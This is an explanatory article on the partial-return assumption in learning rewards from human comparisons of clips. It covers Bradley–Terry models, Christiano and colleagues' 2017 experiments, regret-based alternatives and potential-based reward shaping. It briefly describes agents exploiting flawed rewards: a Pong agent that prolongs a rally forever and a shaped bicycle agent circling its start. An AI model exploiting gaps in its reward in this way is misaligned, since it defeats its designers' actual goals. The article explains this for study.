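# The partial-return assumption: learning rewards as if people prefer the clip with the greater summed reward

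## What the assumption says and the concepts it uses

The partial-return assumption is a hypothesis about how people choose the better of two short clips of a machine's behaviour. Under the hypothesis, each moment in a clip has a numerical worth, and people tend to pick the clip whose numbers add up to more. The wider the gap between the two sums, the stronger the tendency. Engineers collect people's choices, use the hypothesis to infer the numbers, and train the machine to earn the highest total it can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) popularised this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with experiments on video games and simulated robots. *SP3O* (2026) names the assumption as the basis of most existing work in the field, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats it as one of two mainstream options.

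### Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the position on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, the state changes (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Some tasks discount later rewards, multiplying a reward received after *t* steps by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received after two steps counts as 8.1. Sums below are undiscounted (γ = 1) unless stated otherwise.

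A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state. The state value is the expected return from a state onward under an optimal policy, unless another policy is named.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. If a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its charger, the state value three steps away is −3. Each step towards the charger brings the same reward, but the state value rises from −3 to −2, then to −1 and then to 0.

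All this requires someone to have written down the rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano and colleagues gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A simple formula for either task may only roughly capture what people want, so an agent can score well on it without doing what anyone wanted. They therefore had people judge the behaviour, and asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

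People compare segments, or clips, which are short sequences of states and actions with no rewards shown. The dataset stores each answer as a pair of segments with a label μ. The label is (1, 0) if the person prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people felt unable to compare.

### The formula

The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. Christiano and colleagues began with a version free of noise, in which a reward function "generates" a person's preferences if the person prefers one segment to another whenever its sum is greater. People are less consistent than that, so the working version gives a probability. Write *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> for the partial returns of clips A and B:

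$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by $e^{R_A}$ gives the other common form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}} = \text{logistic}(R_A - R_B)$$

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 where the difference is zero.

Suppose clip A has rewards (1, 0, 2) and clip B has rewards (0, 1, 0), so their sums are 3 and 1. The ratio form gives the probability of choosing A as $e^3 / (e^3 + e^1) \approx 20.1 / 22.8 \approx 0.88$. The logistic form gives the same result, since the sums differ by 2 and logistic(2) is about 0.88. The model therefore predicts that people choose A about 88% of the time. Only the difference between the sums affects the prediction, so sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. This causes trouble in tasks that can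 end early.

The partial-return model uses a formula much older than reinforcement learning. In the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, each item has a positive worth π, and item *i* beats item *j* with probability π<sub>*i*</sub> / (π<sub>*i*</sub> + π<sub>*j*</sub>). Setting each clip's worth to *e* raised to its partial return gives the partial-return model. Ernst Zermelo had used the same ratio in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley came to it through food tasting. He explained in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that tasting has no natural measuring scale and that tasters tire, so it helps to give them only a few samples at a time.

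Psychologists know the formula as the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which applies to any number of options. Under this rule, the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total worth of all the options. With two options, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) retraces how Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from a single axiom, that removing some options doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of choosing the others. For example, if a diner picks soup 20% of the time and salad 10% of the time from a long menu, the diner should pick soup two times in three when offered only those two.

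The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits. The choice of curve matters little to the dispute over partial return.

The partial-return model is stricter than the model used for taste tests, which gives each item its own free score. Even the taste-test model can fail to fit, because four versions of a product make six pairs and the model has only three free numbers to account for all six. Bradley checked it on 372 judgements of four such versions and saw no reason to doubt the fit. He added that it usually held up in food and consumer testing, and that where it failed, one or more of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. In the partial-return model, a clip's score must be the sum of the rewards of its steps, and a step keeps its reward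 in every clip where it occurs. This restriction makes the method useful because it turns judgements of whole clips into a reward for each step, which an agent can train on. Bradley's results don't support the restriction, because his tasters weren't asked to judge sums.

### Fitting the rewards, and the role of noise

To find the rewards, a learning program starts from some guess *r̂*, usually a neural network, and adjusts it to make the collected answers as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss:

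$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the current guess assigns the rewards of the example above, a person who picks clip A adds −log 0.88, or 0.13, to the loss, and a person who picks B adds 2.13. A guess that gives every pair even odds adds 0.69 per pair, so a confident prediction adds less than that when it is right and more when it is wrong. The fitting produces the learned reward. In experiments, researchers often compare it with a ground-truth reward, a reward function that they treat as the real goal and hide from the learner.

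The loss does not require partial return. As Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the loss is incomplete without a preference model for *P*, and using a different model in the same loss gives a different algorithm.

Many papers include one more number, which sets how noisy the choices are:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha\,(R_A - R_B)\big)$$

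*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) calls α the inverse temperature (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's judgements). *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* writes the same quantity as β and uses it to represent human rationality. In the example, the probability of 0.88 falls to 0.73 at α = 0.5 and rises to 0.98 at α = 2. The probability of choosing the clip with the greater sum approaches 0.5 as α approaches zero, and 1 as α grows without limit.

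A change in temperature can exactly offset a change in reward scale. For example, doubling every reward and halving α leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful judge with small rewards from a careless judge with large ones. Most authors set α to 1 and let the size of the learned rewards absorb the difference. This is harmless for the agent, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues mention that the two need separate treatment when the loss contains another term that depends on the rewards, because rescaling the rewards changes that term and changing the temperature does not.

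The noise in people's choices also carries information about how much the sums differ. If people pick A 88% of the time, the logarithm of the odds, log(0.88 / 0.12), recovers the gap of 2. A perfectly consistent judge would pick A every time, which would show that A's sum is greater but not by how much. So the method learns the size of a difference from how often people choose the clip with the smaller sum, and this works only if their errors follow the assumed curve. Knox and colleagues regard that dependence as undesirable.

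### What a user of the formula accepts

Anyone who fits rewards this way takes on several commitments about the people who give the labels.

- Rewards add up. A clip worth (3, 0, 0) ties with one worth (1, 1, 1). Someone who judges a clip by its worst moment, or by whether a manoeuvre came off as a whole, does not fit.
- Without discounting, order within the clip is irrelevant. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and thought explicit discounting would be just as reasonable. With γ = 0.5, the rewards (1, 0, 2) come to 1.5 and the reverse order to 2.25, where the plain sum is 3 both ways. But discounting needs a γ, and Knox and colleagues are wary of fixing one below 1 by hand, since psychologists and economists have found that people do not generally discount at a constant rate per step.
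- Nothing before or after the clip counts. The values of the states where a clip begins and ends do not enter the formula. In chess, where the reward comes only with the result, any two clips from the middle of a game have equal sums, however brilliant or hopeless the moves.
- How an outcome came about does not count either. A winning lottery ticket gets full credit, although buying it was a bad bet.
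- One noise level fits every comparison. A gap of 2 means 0.88 whether the clips are easy to tell apart or bewildering, and whoever is watching.

Christiano and colleagues relaxed the last of these. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right answer is obvious, and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This lowers the example's 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They did not explain why they chose 10%. Knox and colleagues estimated the rate from data in their variant.

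Pooling several people's answers also assumes that one reward function fits all of them. In an early example from Bradley and Terry, which Bradley retells, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Pork from one diet won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. The pooled result is eight wins in twenty, which doesn't match either judge's preferences.

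### Two questions to keep apart

Whether people prefer the clip with the greater summed reward is a descriptive question, which researchers can test by showing people clips whose rewards are known and comparing their choices with the assumption's predictions. The normative question is whether labels given in exactly this way would teach an agent the right goal. Knox and colleagues frame this as asking which preference model we would want people to follow if we could pick one.

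A preference model might describe people poorly and still be a good way to label clips, in which case it could be worth training labellers to follow it. Knox and colleagues are confident that instruction and interface design can shift how people judge. It is also possible that a model describes people well but the labels it produces lack the information the learner needs, and then collecting more of them would not help. Where a program labels the clips from a known reward, as in much benchmark research, the question of whether the model describes people does not arise.

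Identifiability makes the normative question precise. In this test, the preference model labels every possible pair of segments of a given length, infinitely many times each, in a task with a ground-truth reward. The model is identifiable if every reward function that minimises the loss on these labels has the same optimal policies as the ground truth, whatever the task and segment length. The reward values may differ. In Knox and colleagues' definition, the learner may also have to infer the discount factor. The test depends only on the information in the labels, so a failure cannot result from too little data or a weak learning program.

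The main rival to partial return as a basis for preference is regret, the expected return that the decisions in a segment gave up compared with the best decisions. Where chance plays no part, it comes to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R_\sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

with *V*\* the state value under the best policy. Let the robot three steps from its charger take one step the wrong way. It receives −1 and now stands four steps away, so its regret is −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2: the wasted step, plus the step needed to undo it. Where chance does play a part, the definition uses the return that each action could be expected to bring, whatever then happened, so bad luck adds no regret. The regret preference model puts the difference in regret through the same logistic curve and favours the clip with less of it. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking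 It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe partial return as always a judgement of outcomes, while regret can also express a judgement of decisions.

The two models agree completely when chance plays no part, both clips start in the same state, and both run to the end of the episode. The start values then cancel, the end values are zero, and only the partial returns remain. Clips of a second or two, cut from the middle of different episodes, rarely meet those conditions.

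## The 2017 Atari and robot experiments that made it the default

Several groups had learned from comparisons before 2017, and most showed people complete runs, or at least runs that began in the same state. In those conditions, the sum of rewards is a fairly safe summary of what a person is judging. Christiano and colleagues applied the sum to clips of one or two seconds, cut from anywhere in an episode. Their agents learned well enough that later researchers copied the formula along with the rest of the method.

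### How earlier methods interpreted a comparison

Swarm robotics was one of the early reasons to ask for comparisons. An expert watching a swarm can tell better behaviour from worse, but she can't easily write a reward for a single robot or show it what to do. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a robot demonstrate one policy after another while the expert ranked each demonstration against the earlier ones. Their program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each demonstration by the share of time spent in each cluster. It then searched for cluster weights that gave higher weighted totals to the demonstrations the expert ranked higher. A robot that spends 70% of its time in a cluster with weight 2 and 30% in one with weight −1 scores 1.1. For demonstrations of equal length, this amounts to adding up a reward for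 each step and dividing by the number of steps.

Akrour and colleagues distinguished these weights from state values. A high weight means only that visiting the state was associated with demonstrations the expert liked, relative to those she had seen so far. The weight can fall later in training, when better behaviour appears. Akrour and colleagues therefore already doubted, in one of the first papers in the field, that the numbers behind a ranking had a fixed meaning.

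In their follow-up, *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) saved the expert's time. She compared each new demonstration only with the best so far, and the algorithm chose demonstrations for the expected benefit of her answer. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, getting a car up a hill and treating cancer.

In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) questioned the practice of turning preferences into numbers. They observed that conventional reinforcement learning compares two runs by their summed rewards, which someone has to make up. Earlier work on medical treatment, for example, had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed using a partial order instead, in which a person may find one run better, find both equally good, or find them impossible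 to compare. Two treatments might be impossible to compare if one shrinks a tumour further but poisons the patient more.

They also gave the example of chess annotators, who use one set of symbols for the quality of a move and another for the quality of a position. The two ratings can disagree. A brilliant move may be the only way to avoid immediate defeat and still leave the player in a poor position, while a player who makes a bad move by missing a checkmate may still be comfortably ahead. Someone comparing two clips of play could reasonably use either scale.

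Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced the idea of comparing short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also in 2012. Their clips lasted ten steps in three of the four test problems and a few seconds in the fourth, a bicycle-riding simulation. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, and the expert picked the one closer to the behaviour she had in mind.

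The model assumes the expert judges clips by a hidden target policy, not by reward. It measures how far each clip strays, step by step, from what that policy would have done from the same starting point. As in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a cumulative normal curve converts the difference between the two totals into the probability that the expert prefers a given clip. If one clip strays by 2 and the other by 3, the expert picks the first 84% of the time at the noise level used. A clip that starts in a terrible position can still be perfect under this model, because it is compared with what the target policy would have done from that position. The method needs a simulator that can put the agent into any chosen state. In the experiments, a program with a known target policy gave the answers.

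By 2016 the formula had nearly reached its present form. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) gave each state a reward, added up the discounted rewards of each run, and put the difference between two runs' sums through a logistic curve. But most of the weight in their likelihood went to a cruder term that checks only whether the preferred run has the greater sum. With 50 comparisons, the logistic term had a weight of 1/50. All their runs started in the same state, or in an imaginary state that led at random to the real one. Their method also needed no model of how the environment behaves, unlike most earlier methods for continuous control tasks.

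Around the same time as Christiano and colleagues, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons to learn rewards for driving. Their program generated pairs of trajectories so that each answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, and they tested it with real people. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built on that work and used a logistic function of the difference between two trajectory scores. Again, both trajectories begin in the same state. Each score is a weighted sum of features of the whole trajectory, such as those that might describe a driving style, so the model does not require the score to be a sum over steps.

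### What changed in 2017

Christiano and colleagues wanted comparisons to work at the scale of deep reinforcement learning. By their account, the continuous problems in earlier work by Akrour's group had four degrees of freedom. Christiano's simulated robots had dozens, and his team's Atari agents learned from screen images. The team replaced weighted features with a neural network that assigns a reward to each observation and action.

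Because the clips were short, the 2017 experiments gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the experiments on whole runs while taking less than ten times as much human time.

Christiano and colleagues adopted the short clips used by Wilson and colleagues but dropped the shared starting state. They explained that an agent in a high-dimensional environment can't simply be placed in a random state, because most such states are unreachable. Their clips therefore "generally begin from different states". They acknowledged that this makes people's comparisons harder to interpret, but argued that their results show the algorithm can cope, even when labellers don't understand how it works.

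In a game, for example, a labeller may notice that one agent is already winning while the other is in serious trouble, and let that influence the choice.

The researchers tried to prevent that through their instructions to the contractors, who were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they actually witnessed in it. For Atari, the instructions added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation, whether it had more lives, or whether it had reached a more advanced level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, contractors were to treat its play as average. In effect, the researchers asked people to judge clips the way the partial-return assumption supposes they do, so the labels are weak evidence about how people compare clips without such instructions.

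Some of the guidance specified the shape of the reward. In Reacher, where a robot arm should stay close to a target, contractors read that being near for a while and far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A summed reward matches that judgement only if the penalty grows faster than the distance. With a squared penalty, distances of 0 and 2 give a total penalty of 4, while distances of 1 and 1 give 2. With a penalty equal to the distance, both clips total 2.

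### How the algorithm works

Three processes run at the same time and feed one another.

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips out of the agent's behaviour and sends some of them to a person for comparison.
3. The program refits the reward predictors to the answers, and the agent continues with the revised rewards.

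Training started with comparisons of clips from an untrained agent. These made up a quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks and totaled 500 on Atari. The rate of comparisons then fell during training, although people worked at uneven rates and followed the schedule only roughly.

The program trains three reward predictors instead of one, each on its own random resample of the answers, and the agent's reward is the average of their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has every predictor forecast the answer to each, and keeps the pairs on which the forecasts differ most. For example, it would prefer a pair for which the predictors put the left clip's chance of winning at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to one for which all three put it at 0.8. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation,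 and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

The fitting itself is ordinary classification with the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a person prefers clip A, and the current predictor gave that choice a probability *P*. Leaving aside the allowance for random answers, the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted reward of any single step is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r_t} = \begin{cases} P - 1 & \text{for a step in A} \\ 1 - P & \text{for a step in B} \end{cases}$$

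With *P* = 0.6, the fit pushes the reward of every step in A up and the reward of every step in B down, both with a strength of 0.4. Even if the person chose A because of a single moment, every step in A gets the same push. Steps in the same clip end up with different rewards only because similar steps also appear in other clips, where people made different choices.

The 10% allowance for random answers limits how much a single surprising label can affect the fit. The formula does not discount rewards, although the agents' own objective did. This mismatch is modest on clips this short. At the agents' discount factors, a reward on the last step of the longest robot clips would count for about 74% as much as the same reward on the first step, and on Atari about 79%.

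| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs with human labels | 1 | 1 |
| Runs averaged for the other curves | 5 | 3 |
| Agent's discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The researchers also adjusted the tasks so that the comparisons would be the only source of information about the goal. They removed variable-length episodes, covered the score on the Atari screen, and hid the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. On the robot tasks, they removed the penalty for large torques from the ground-truth reward, because a person watching a video can't see torque. This change made the partial-return assumption more plausible.

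### Results

A program labelled clips by their true summed reward, for comparison with the human labels. Such a program is now often called a scripted teacher. Other agents were trained directly on the true reward in the usual way.

On the robot tasks, the scripted teacher gave 350, 700 or 1,400 labels. With 700, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. Human labels were usually slightly less effective than scripted ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task.

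The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a great deal without reaching it. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested that labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours might explain the difference. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

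Contractors spent three to five seconds on the average comparison, so each experiment needed only 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

The showpieces were behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers labelled themselves in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them. Tasks like these have no true sum to check the learned one against, so the evidence is that the videos look right.

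The evidence from human labels is weaker than the headline result suggests. Every human-label curve comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. In deep reinforcement learning, two runs of the same program can produce quite different results, so a small gap between human and synthetic labels on any one task means little, whichever labels did better.

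### Where the labels did better than the assumption predicts

If the partial-return model were exactly right and the fit perfect, the learned reward would match the true one up to differences that don't affect the agent's behavior. Human labels are noisier than the scripted teacher's, so they could at best do as well, and neither should beat training on the true reward. The experiments contain three exceptions to these expectations.

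In the Ant task, where a simulated four-legged robot should move to the right, 700 human labels clearly beat the synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told contractors to prefer a robot standing upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning. So labels that departed from the true sum produced an agent that scored better on that sum. This is only weak evidence against partial return as a description of people, because the contractors were following instructions and a sum can represent a reward for each upright moment.

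Enduro rewards passing other cars, which an agent driving more or less at random hardly ever manages. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled for that reason. Agents trained on synthetic labels struggled too, because a clip in which the car closes in on a rival without passing earns nothing. According to Christiano and colleagues, human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their answers beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm. It did about as well as DQN, an earlier deep learning method for Atari games.

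The contractors' instructions for Enduro mentioned passing cars and not being passed, but didn't mention catching up. People seem to have credited a car for where it was heading, even though the instructions told them to judge only what they saw. The learning algorithm was the same for both kinds of label, so the labels are the natural explanation for the gap. But there was only one run, and the researchers offered their account of the labelling as an interpretation, without publishing a count of how people judged such clips.

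A defender of the assumption could reply that perhaps people find catching up good in itself, in which case they are still adding up rewards, only different ones from the game's. The comparisons can't settle this, because the learner fits whatever reward best explains them. But an agent that keeps catching up and dropping back is doing well only if catching up is good in itself, rather than good because it leads to passing.

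The third exception involves no human labellers. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents on the robot tasks did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggested that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. The script that produced the labels followed the partial-return assumption exactly, so a labeller's foresight can't be the cause. Something in the fitting or the data moved credit to earlier steps, so a learned reward that gives credit to earlier steps doesn't by itself prove that people looked ahead.

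None of these surprises hurt performance. Each departure from the true reward made the task easier to learn, which may be why the paper treats the surprises as a bonus rather than a problem with the model.

### What the experiments left untested

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They tried random questions, a single predictor, labels gathered only at the beginning, less regularisation, and single-step clips. In a sixth variant, the predictor learned from the true total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. This worked much worse than using comparisons on the robot tasks, where reward sizes varied a lot, and neither better nor worse overall on Atari.

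None of the six variants replaced the sum. Even the one without comparisons fits a total over the clip's steps. The experiments also measured how well the agents performed, not how well the formula predicted the contractors' choices. A preference model can be wrong about many individual choices and still produce a reward that trains a good agent. So the results are strong evidence that the whole system works but only weak evidence that people prefer the clip with the greater summed reward.

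The variant that collected labels only early in training suggests how errors in the reward might have gone unnoticed. On Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that had learned not to lose points but not to win any, and the same rally went on forever. The reward predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent had exploited what was missing. When people label clips throughout training, they see the strange behaviour and vote against it. This corrects errors whatever their source, so it would also tend to hide mistakes that come from a wrong preference model. Systems that learn from a fixed set of comparisons don't get this correction.

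### The formula from 2018 to 2026

Within a few years the formula had become standard. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, describe it as the approach of most prior work. Their list includes a 2018 paper on games by Ibarz and colleagues, and PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that became one of the most popular starting points for new methods. PEBBLE improved other parts of the method, by having the agent explore before anyone answers a question and by making better use of old experience.

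Xue and colleagues built their method on PEBBLE and kept its settings. They studied disagreement between labellers by simulating a hundred labellers per task, who differed in how often they made mistakes and how much weight they gave to the early part of a clip. The learner still fit all their answers with the standard model, which uses the unweighted sum of rewards.

The formula also spread to work with different aims. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) train robots to learn varied skills while avoiding ones that people would find unsafe or awkward. They take the formula from Christiano and colleagues and from PEBBLE, then multiply the learned reward by a constant and add it to a second reward for variety. The scale of the learned reward matters here, because doubling it changes the balance between safety and variety.

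Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, applied the method to the choices of a self-driving car just before an unavoidable collision. They follow Christiano and colleagues in writing out the sum over a trajectory, but each of their 200 scenarios consists of a single decision, so the sum has one term. The assumption makes no difference there and was carried over with the method.

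Language models are the largest application of learning from comparisons, and *SP3O* counts the best-known language-model papers among those that assume the formula. The items compared are whole answers, usually to the same prompt. As in the older work, they share a start and run to the end, so most of the problems with short clips don't arise.

The formula has lasted in large part because it is convenient. To compute a partial return, a program runs the reward network on each step of the clip and adds up the outputs. This doesn't require a model of what the environment will do next, or a simulator that can return to a chosen state, which Wilson and colleagues' method needed. The resulting reward works with practically any reinforcement learning algorithm, so researchers can switch to a better one without changing the rest of the system.

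The alternatives to partial return are more demanding. To use regret, the learner needs the state values of the best policy under a reward function it is still trying to learn, and these values change whenever the reward estimate does. *SP3O* also raises the problem that people may not know the best policy, in which case they can't judge how far a clip falls short of it. Its own preference model adds to the summed reward an estimate of how well the policy shown in the clip would do after the clip ends. This requires less of the person than regret does, but more than adding up what happens in the clip.

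## Two clips with equal sums: start states, end states and reward shaping

An agent walks along a corridor with a goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal, so the best policy is to go straight there. In clip A the agent moves from 5 steps away from the goal to 3 steps away, and in clip B it moves from 3 steps away to 5. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will pick each clip half the time.

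Most people would probably pick A. Knox and colleagues used a pair of clips with the same sums and regrets in their 2023 paper, and suspected that their readers would prefer the one that heads for the goal. When they collected human judgements of a delivery game, regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. In the corridor, the state value at distance *d* is −*d*, so A has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and B has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people pick A 98% of the time.

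The same tie can occur in any task where the aim is to finish quickly and every step carries the same penalty. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only what they saw happen in the clip. That instruction would not remove the problem, because a viewer who knows where the goal is can see the agent walk away from it in the clip.

In another example, from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, partial return favours the clip that most people would probably reject. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash but ends up with only a scrape. Suppose that a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash has a reward of −100, and the speeding car can no longer stop by the end of its clip. The speeding car's clip sums to 0 and the scraped car's clip to −5, so the partial-return model predicts that people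 pick the speeding car more than 99% of the time. The speeding car's clip has a regret of 100, because the car started out safe, and the scraped car's clip has a regret of 0, because the car did as well as it still could.

The partial-return answer has some merit here, because nothing bad has happened yet in the speeding car's clip. If the collection also includes clips of the crash, the learned reward will include the −100, and the reinforcement learning algorithm can learn that driving at walls leads to it. People then have to judge only the events in a clip, because the algorithm accounts for what those events lead to. This works if people ignore the coming crash. If they take it into account, the learned reward will penalize the steps before the crash, as though speeding towards a wall were bad in itself.

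### Changing the rewards without changing the goal

The tie in the corridor depends on the choice of reward function. Other reward functions with exactly the same optimal policies can give either clip the greater sum.

Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding rewards to help an agent learn faster. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described building up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple tasks. Reward shaping is easy to get wrong with machines. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of a simulated bicycle. The agent gained reward when it headed for the goal and lost none when it turned back, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

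The same problem arises in the corridor if a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then gives a reward of 2, while a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back gives a total of 1, and the agent can repeat this for ever instead of finishing.

The remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, did this by giving every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. The new reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

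$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, if the potential rises by 3 with each square closer to the goal, a step forward has a reward of 2 and a step back has a reward of −4. The rewards for going forward and back still sum to −2, as they did before shaping.

The theorem is that this change leaves the optimal policies the same, whatever the potentials, though badly chosen potentials can slow the agent's learning. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change other than this one or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had published a result similar to the theorem in 1975.

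Undiscounted tasks must meet two extra conditions, according to Klassen. Every policy must eventually reach a terminal state, and the terminal state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise, in a task with two exits, a potential of 10 at only one of them would add a reward of 10 for leaving that way. The corridor doesn't strictly meet the condition on policies, because an agent could pace back and forth for ever, but it is simple enough to check directly.

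### The telescoping sum

The proof rests on a cancellation, and the same cancellation shows what shaping does to a clip. Take a clip that passes through the states *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, without discounting. Adding up the shaped rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = R + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where *R* is the original partial return. The potential of every state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. The sum telescopes, leaving only the last state and the first. With discounting, the potential of the last state also gets a factor of γ<sup>*n*</sup>.

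A whole episode ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero, so shaping changes the return only by −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). In a discounted task that never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero if the potentials are bounded. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the agent's policy does not affect where it starts, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats all shaped versions of a reward as equivalent, which makes it possible to choose one that is easier for people to read.

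When clips come from the middle of an episode, their first and last states vary from clip to clip, so shaping changes some partial returns more than others.

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, shaping makes a step forward worth −1 + 1 = 0 and a step back worth −1 − 1 = −2. Clip A then sums to 0 and clip B to −4, so the model that predicted a tie now predicts that people pick A 98% of the time. The best policy is still to walk straight to the goal, since steps forward earn 0 and all other steps earn less.

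The potential could also be plus the distance to the goal, which is an odd choice but a valid one in a corridor of finite length. Each step forward would then have a reward of −2 and each step back a reward of 0. Walking straight to the goal would still be the optimal policy, because an agent that backs away has to come forward again. But the model would now predict that 98% of people prefer the clip in which the agent walks away.

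| Potential at distance *d* | Step forward | Step back | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| −*d*/2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| −*d* | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 98% |
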